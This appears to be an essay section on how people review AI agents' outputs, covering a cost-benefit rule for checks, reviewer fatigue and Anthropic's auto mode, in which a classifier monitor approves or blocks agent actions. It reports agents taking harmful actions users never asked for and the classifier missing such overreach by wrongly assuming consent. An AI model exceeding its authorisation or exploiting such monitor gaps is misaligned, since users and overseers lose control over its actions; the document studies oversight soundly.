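People can review less without becoming lazy, because a check that was once worth the time may stop being worth it. Take the share of faulty outputs, p, and the detection rate, d, from the formula for uncaught errors, and let L be the loss from a fault that goes through and c the cost of the check. On average, a check prevents a loss of p × d × L, so it pays when

p × d × L > c

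Suppose an uncaught error takes 100 minutes to repair, a check takes three minutes, and a check finds 60% of errors. (The numbers here and in the examples below are illustrative.) If 8% of outputs are faulty, a check saves an average of 0.08 × 0.6 × 100 = 4.8 minutes, so it is worth doing. If only 2% are faulty, it saves 1.2 minutes, which is less than the time it takes. The break-even point is an error rate of 5%. Someone whose AI system's error rate falls from 8% to 2% therefore has a good reason to stop checking every output, even though each remaining error is as harmful as before.

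The same person should still check outputs with a larger potential loss. If a command could destroy a week's work, say 2,400 minutes, a three-minute check is worthwhile even when only one such command in 400 is faulty. This supports the selective approach that most practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey describe. That approach also requires a quick look at every output to find the high-stakes ones. Glancing at 500 prompts for two seconds each would take about 17 minutes a day, which is manageable, but people have to keep reading the prompts when they glance at them.

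Often someone else bears part of the loss. A developer may save three minutes by skipping a check and leave a colleague to spend the 100 minutes on repairs. If half of the loss falls on others, a check at the 8% error rate saves the requester only 2.4 minutes, less than the three it takes, though it saves 4.8 minutes in total. A requester who considers only their own time will then skip checks that are worthwhile overall. Invented legal citations likewise take up the time of the other side's lawyers.

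An employer could try to correct this by rewarding people for the errors they catch. In the example, a check finds an error 4.8% of the time at the higher error rate, so the reward for each catch would have to be worth at least 62.5 minutes to make up for the time spent checking. At the lower error rate it would have to be worth 250 minutes, and at an error rate of 0.1%, more than 80 hours. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models workers who choose how much effort to put into correcting an AI's output. According to that paper, Bastani and Cachon (2025) showed that under certain payment schemes, the cost of keeping people attentive can grow rapidly as the AI becomes more accurate.

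The rule describes when checking is worthwhile, but people seldom know p or d and have to judge from experience, which can mislead them. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they missed the hidden defect. They also spent much longer on the task when they found the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it.

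A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when a single task with correct code came in between. The second group included only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, it suggests that people's estimate of p depends more on what they last saw the agent do than on its overall record.

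Trust can also reinforce itself. In the workplace survey, users who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, so they would have been less likely to discover errors that could have lowered their trust.

### Ten times as many outputs

Volume makes the effect stronger. If a person handles 50 outputs a day and 8% are faulty, there are four errors a day. If they check 80% of the outputs and a check finds 60% of the errors, as before, about two errors a day get through: 50 × 0.08 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) = 2.1.

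If a better system produces 500 outputs a day, 2% of them faulty, and the person checks 10% of the outputs and catches 60% of the errors in those, about nine of the ten daily errors get through (500 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.6) = 9.4).

| | Fewer outputs | More outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs per day | 50 | 500 |
| Share faulty | 8% | 2% |
| Share checked | 80% | 10% |
| Checks per day | 40 | 50 |
| Time spent checking | 2 hours | 2.5 hours |
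| Errors caught per day | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Uncaught errors per day | 2.1 | 9.4 |

The person now checks 50 outputs a day instead of 40, but lets through more than four times as many errors. Checking 80% of outputs, as before, would mean 400 checks and 20 hours of work a day. Even checking all 500 would let through four errors, about twice as many as at the start, because the person still misses 40% of the errors in the outputs they check.

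From their own experience, the person would think things had gone much better than they had. They used to catch about two errors a day and now catch one every day or two. Judged by the errors they catch per output, the system appears 32 times as reliable as before, but it is only four times as reliable. Some of the errors they miss will come to light later and correct this impression, but others may surface in someone else's work or not at all.

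The second arrangement may still be better, even though more errors go uncaught. The person gets ten times as much output, and the share of outputs with an uncaught error falls from about 4% to 2%. If each output is very valuable and each error wastes 100 minutes, the change could be well worth making. It is much less attractive if a single error can be disastrous, or if the requester gets the extra output while other people receive the errors.

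*Flow-by-Flow* makes a similar calculation for an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. The increase comes entirely from the higher volume, since reviewers are as careful as before.

One response is to ask people about fewer actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that a system that sends its reviewer 500 requests a day may be less safe than one that sends five. Turan tested the idea in a simulation with 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer caught every danger up to a set number of requests, then became less reliable with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. When that number was 25, the safest policy sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending the reviewer every action let 57% of the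 dangerous ones through.

The simulation shows the consequences of reviewers tiring in this way, but it assumes that they do. Anthropic's finding that testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on fits that assumption. However, its testers caught only about 17% of them even early in a session, less than Turan's simulated reviewer catches when completely exhausted. If fresh reviewers already miss most dangerous commands, reducing fatigue can bring only a limited improvement.

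Yan also found that fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Another group of 35 participants set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants approved 67% of the prompts about actions beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who were asked about everything. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because people who had chosen "never" for a category did not see prompts about it. Setting the rules may also have made participants feel in control and therefore more relaxed about individual requests.

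### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. On 14 August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. Users who had already set their own default kept it, and large organisations could still decide for themselves. In late October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the new default to most Claude apps on these plans, which many people who have never written a shell command use.

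In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval. A separate AI model, called a classifier, checks most other actions, including shell commands, and allows or blocks each one. Anthropic explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification cannot affect its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

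The requester now has far fewer decisions to make. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Other companies have made similar changes. Cursor reports that its automated reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it examines, and that only about 7% of chats that use it are interrupted at all.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their tasks or habits may explain some of the gap. Still, the comparison suggests that manual approval gave little protection in practice. Willison accepts that frequent requests for approval don't keep people safe,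 but he would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm.

The automated check also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the cases it missed, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic said that relying on the check could be a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, but an improvement for those who had been skipping the prompts.

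In principle, a filter like this also makes the remaining prompts more worth reading. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and ten of them are bad. If the classifier misses 17% of bad actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, as it did in the same round of tests, it would block about eight bad actions and four harmless ones. About two in three blocked actions would then be bad, compared with one in 100 actions before filtering. By the rule for when a check is worthwhile, almost any look at a blocked action would be justified.

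People may still approve what the filter passes to them. In a third group in Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participants. Those ten included all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved 46% of the seven, even though these made up most of the requests they saw, but some may have been happy with the extra help.

Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Under the old default, the agent would stop and ask before such a change. In auto mode it may go ahead without asking, so a user who wants to review the change has to switch modes or write a rule beforehand.
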